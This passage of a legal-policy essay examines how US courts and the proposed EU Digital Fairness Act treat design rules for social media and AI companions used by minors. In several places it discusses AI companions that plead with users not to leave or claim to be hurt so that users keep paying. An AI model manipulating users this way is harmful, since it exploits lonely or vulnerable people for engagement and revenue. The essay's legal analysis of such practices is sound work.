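A court can still block a rule about design. Virginia set a default limit of one hour of social media for under-16s from January 2026. On 27 February, a federal judge concluded that the trade group NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge and blocked enforcement while the case continued (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

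One possible explanation is that a child without an algorithmic feed can still read the same posts, while a time limit cuts off everything once the hour is up. If so, the features in Adam's Law carry different legal risks. Its daily limit on chatbot use looks a lot like Virginia's rule, whereas keeping memory off by default leaves a child free to talk about anything.

Other courts have been more willing to accept limits for minors. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio's social media law. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, criticise the court for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence that the effects on children are mixed. They trace the trend to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision allowing age checks for pornography sites, which they had warned would spread to other kinds of website.

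### Lawsuits over design

Injured users can also sue a company for a defective product under existing law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman who had used social media since childhood, and awarded $6 million (张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*). As a teenager, she had spent up to 16 hours a day on the platforms. Her lawyers challenged the platforms' design, and their evidence included a 2015 document in which Meta staff discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them online.

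American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so it is more practical to focus on design features such as infinite scrolling, which the company creates itself.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of the 14-year-old in Florida. She let most of the case continue. She wasn't ready at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she allowed product liability claims about defects in the app but not about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

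Lawsuits like these can make a rating matter, though they don't produce one. A company that gave 13-year-olds a feature rated for ages 16 and up would have trouble convincing a jury that nobody had warned it.

### Whether a companion's manner is speech

The developer of an AI companion has a serious argument that the companion's manner is expression. The developer decides whether a persona is warm, jealous or needy, much as a novelist does with a character, and the state can't order a novelist to make a character less clingy. Users also have a right to hear speech, whoever or whatever produces it. On this view, New York's ban on giving minors flattery or personal opinions plainly regulates content, because nobody can tell whether a reply breaks the rule without reading it.

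One answer is that speech needs a speaker. Nobody at the company chose the words "please don't go", and a model trained to keep people talking may produce them even if nobody wanted to say them. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that decisions made by an AI tool might be further removed from human expression, and so get less protection. But developers do choose personas, sometimes in great detail, and a company has a stronger claim to be the author the more carefully it writes the character.

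A better answer considers the purpose of the words. The state can punish a shop assistant for falsely telling a customer that an offer ends tonight, even though he is speaking. If an AI companion says it is hurt so that a user will keep her subscription, a court could treat this as a misleading sales technique, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This argument is stronger for appeals linked to a payment than for a free companion's claim that it missed the user.

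The argument is therefore strongest against rules on what a chatbot may say and weakest against rules on settings, because a rule on notifications or memory can operate without anyone reading the chatbot's replies. New York's rules are more vulnerable to it than California's, since most of the twelve features New York bans consist of generating particular outputs.

Even a rule about what a system can do may lead to a free-speech lawsuit. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which can remove the clothes from people in photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick and Gellis condemn the apps but think the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional. A developer could similarly argue that a limit on memory restricts the conversations that memory makes possible, although most conversations would be unaffected.

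### Labels the state requires

A state that can't restrict a feature might still require a label, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, but it is much harder for states to require them to express opinions.

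Two cases suggest how courts might treat age ratings. In 2006, a federal appeals court struck down an Illinois law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit games, because deciding which games needed the sticker was a matter of opinion. In 2024, another appeals court blocked a Texas law requiring booksellers to rate books for sexual content before selling them to schools, because the ratings required judgment and weren't simply facts.

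By this standard, "Remembers past conversations" should be fairly safe and "Unsuitable under 16" much less so. "May cause emotional dependence" would probably be the hardest to defend because there is so little research on children. Feature labels are therefore easier to defend legally than age ratings, although parents seem to find age ratings more useful.

Cases about warnings on social media may clarify the limits. Minnesota requires platforms to show mental health warnings on the login page, and NetChoice argues that this makes the platforms "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. NetChoice also sued New York on 13 November 2026 over warnings that the state would write, as Foster (2026) announced for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*.

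A state can't easily give a private rating the force of law. Minnesota once set a $25 fine for minors who bought or rented games that the ESRB had rated Mature or Adults Only. A federal appeals court blocked the law in 2008 because the state hadn't proved that the games caused harm. A shop can still use a rating in its own sales policy even if the state can't use it as the basis for a fine.

### The European route

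European law also protects expression, but courts there usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate rather than starting from a near-ban on rules about content. Even so, according to the Chinese report on the Los Angeles case, France's Constitutional Council stopped a law that would have barred under-15s from social media, citing freedom of expression, privacy and the method of checking ages.

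The European Commission has mostly avoided the question of speech by treating manipulative design as a matter for consumer law. On 11 November 2026 it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act on children's safety online put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation for the first time.

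The act would cover any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. A companion on a website would therefore have the same duties as one in an app store. The main provisions on design would:

- ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with a list of practices that are always illegal;
- ban paid loot boxes and pay-to-win mechanics for under-18s, and let everyone else switch loot boxes off;
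- keep virtual currencies off for minors until a parent approves them;
- let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions.

The list of illegal practices might affect farewell appeals. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which summarises a leaked draft, the list includes constant pressure to change a choice the consumer has already made, and notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion that pleads repeatedly after a user has said goodbye could arguably break the first rule, though a single plea probably wouldn't count as constant pressure. A message that "Emma misses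 you" could break the second.

According to press reports on the draft, the off switch would also apply to AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. This should work for an assistant with an optional persona, but an app that offers only a simulated girlfriend might have no other features left to use once the relationship is switched off.

The Commission considered turning attention-seeking features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, disagrees. She notes that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in to such features. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls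 so tedious that people give up. She also wants the law to make clear that offering an off switch does not excuse a manipulative feature.

Her objection is convincing for farewell appeals, which users didn't ask for and would hardly miss. It is weaker for friendliness or memory, because many people choose companions for those features. The Commission estimates that the act would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. A similar estimate for companions would require someone to decide whether an evening's conversation counts as lost time.

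The act would also change how authorities judge practices that affect vulnerable people. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the test would include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, and a companion app that exploited it would then be more likely to break the law. Ordinary loneliness might not qualify, though it is probably a more common reason for downloading a companion app.

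Enforcement would be much stronger than PEGI's. The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It could also add practices to the list of illegal designs without a new law, which would help if developers found new ways to keep people talking.

This is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law took effect.

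The act would give PEGI only part of what it wants. It regulates practices directly, so it might not make Steam display an age rating. It would also set a higher minimum age for loot boxes than PEGI does. A 16-year-old could still buy a football game rated 16, but the publisher would have to stop him from paying for random packs until he turned 18.
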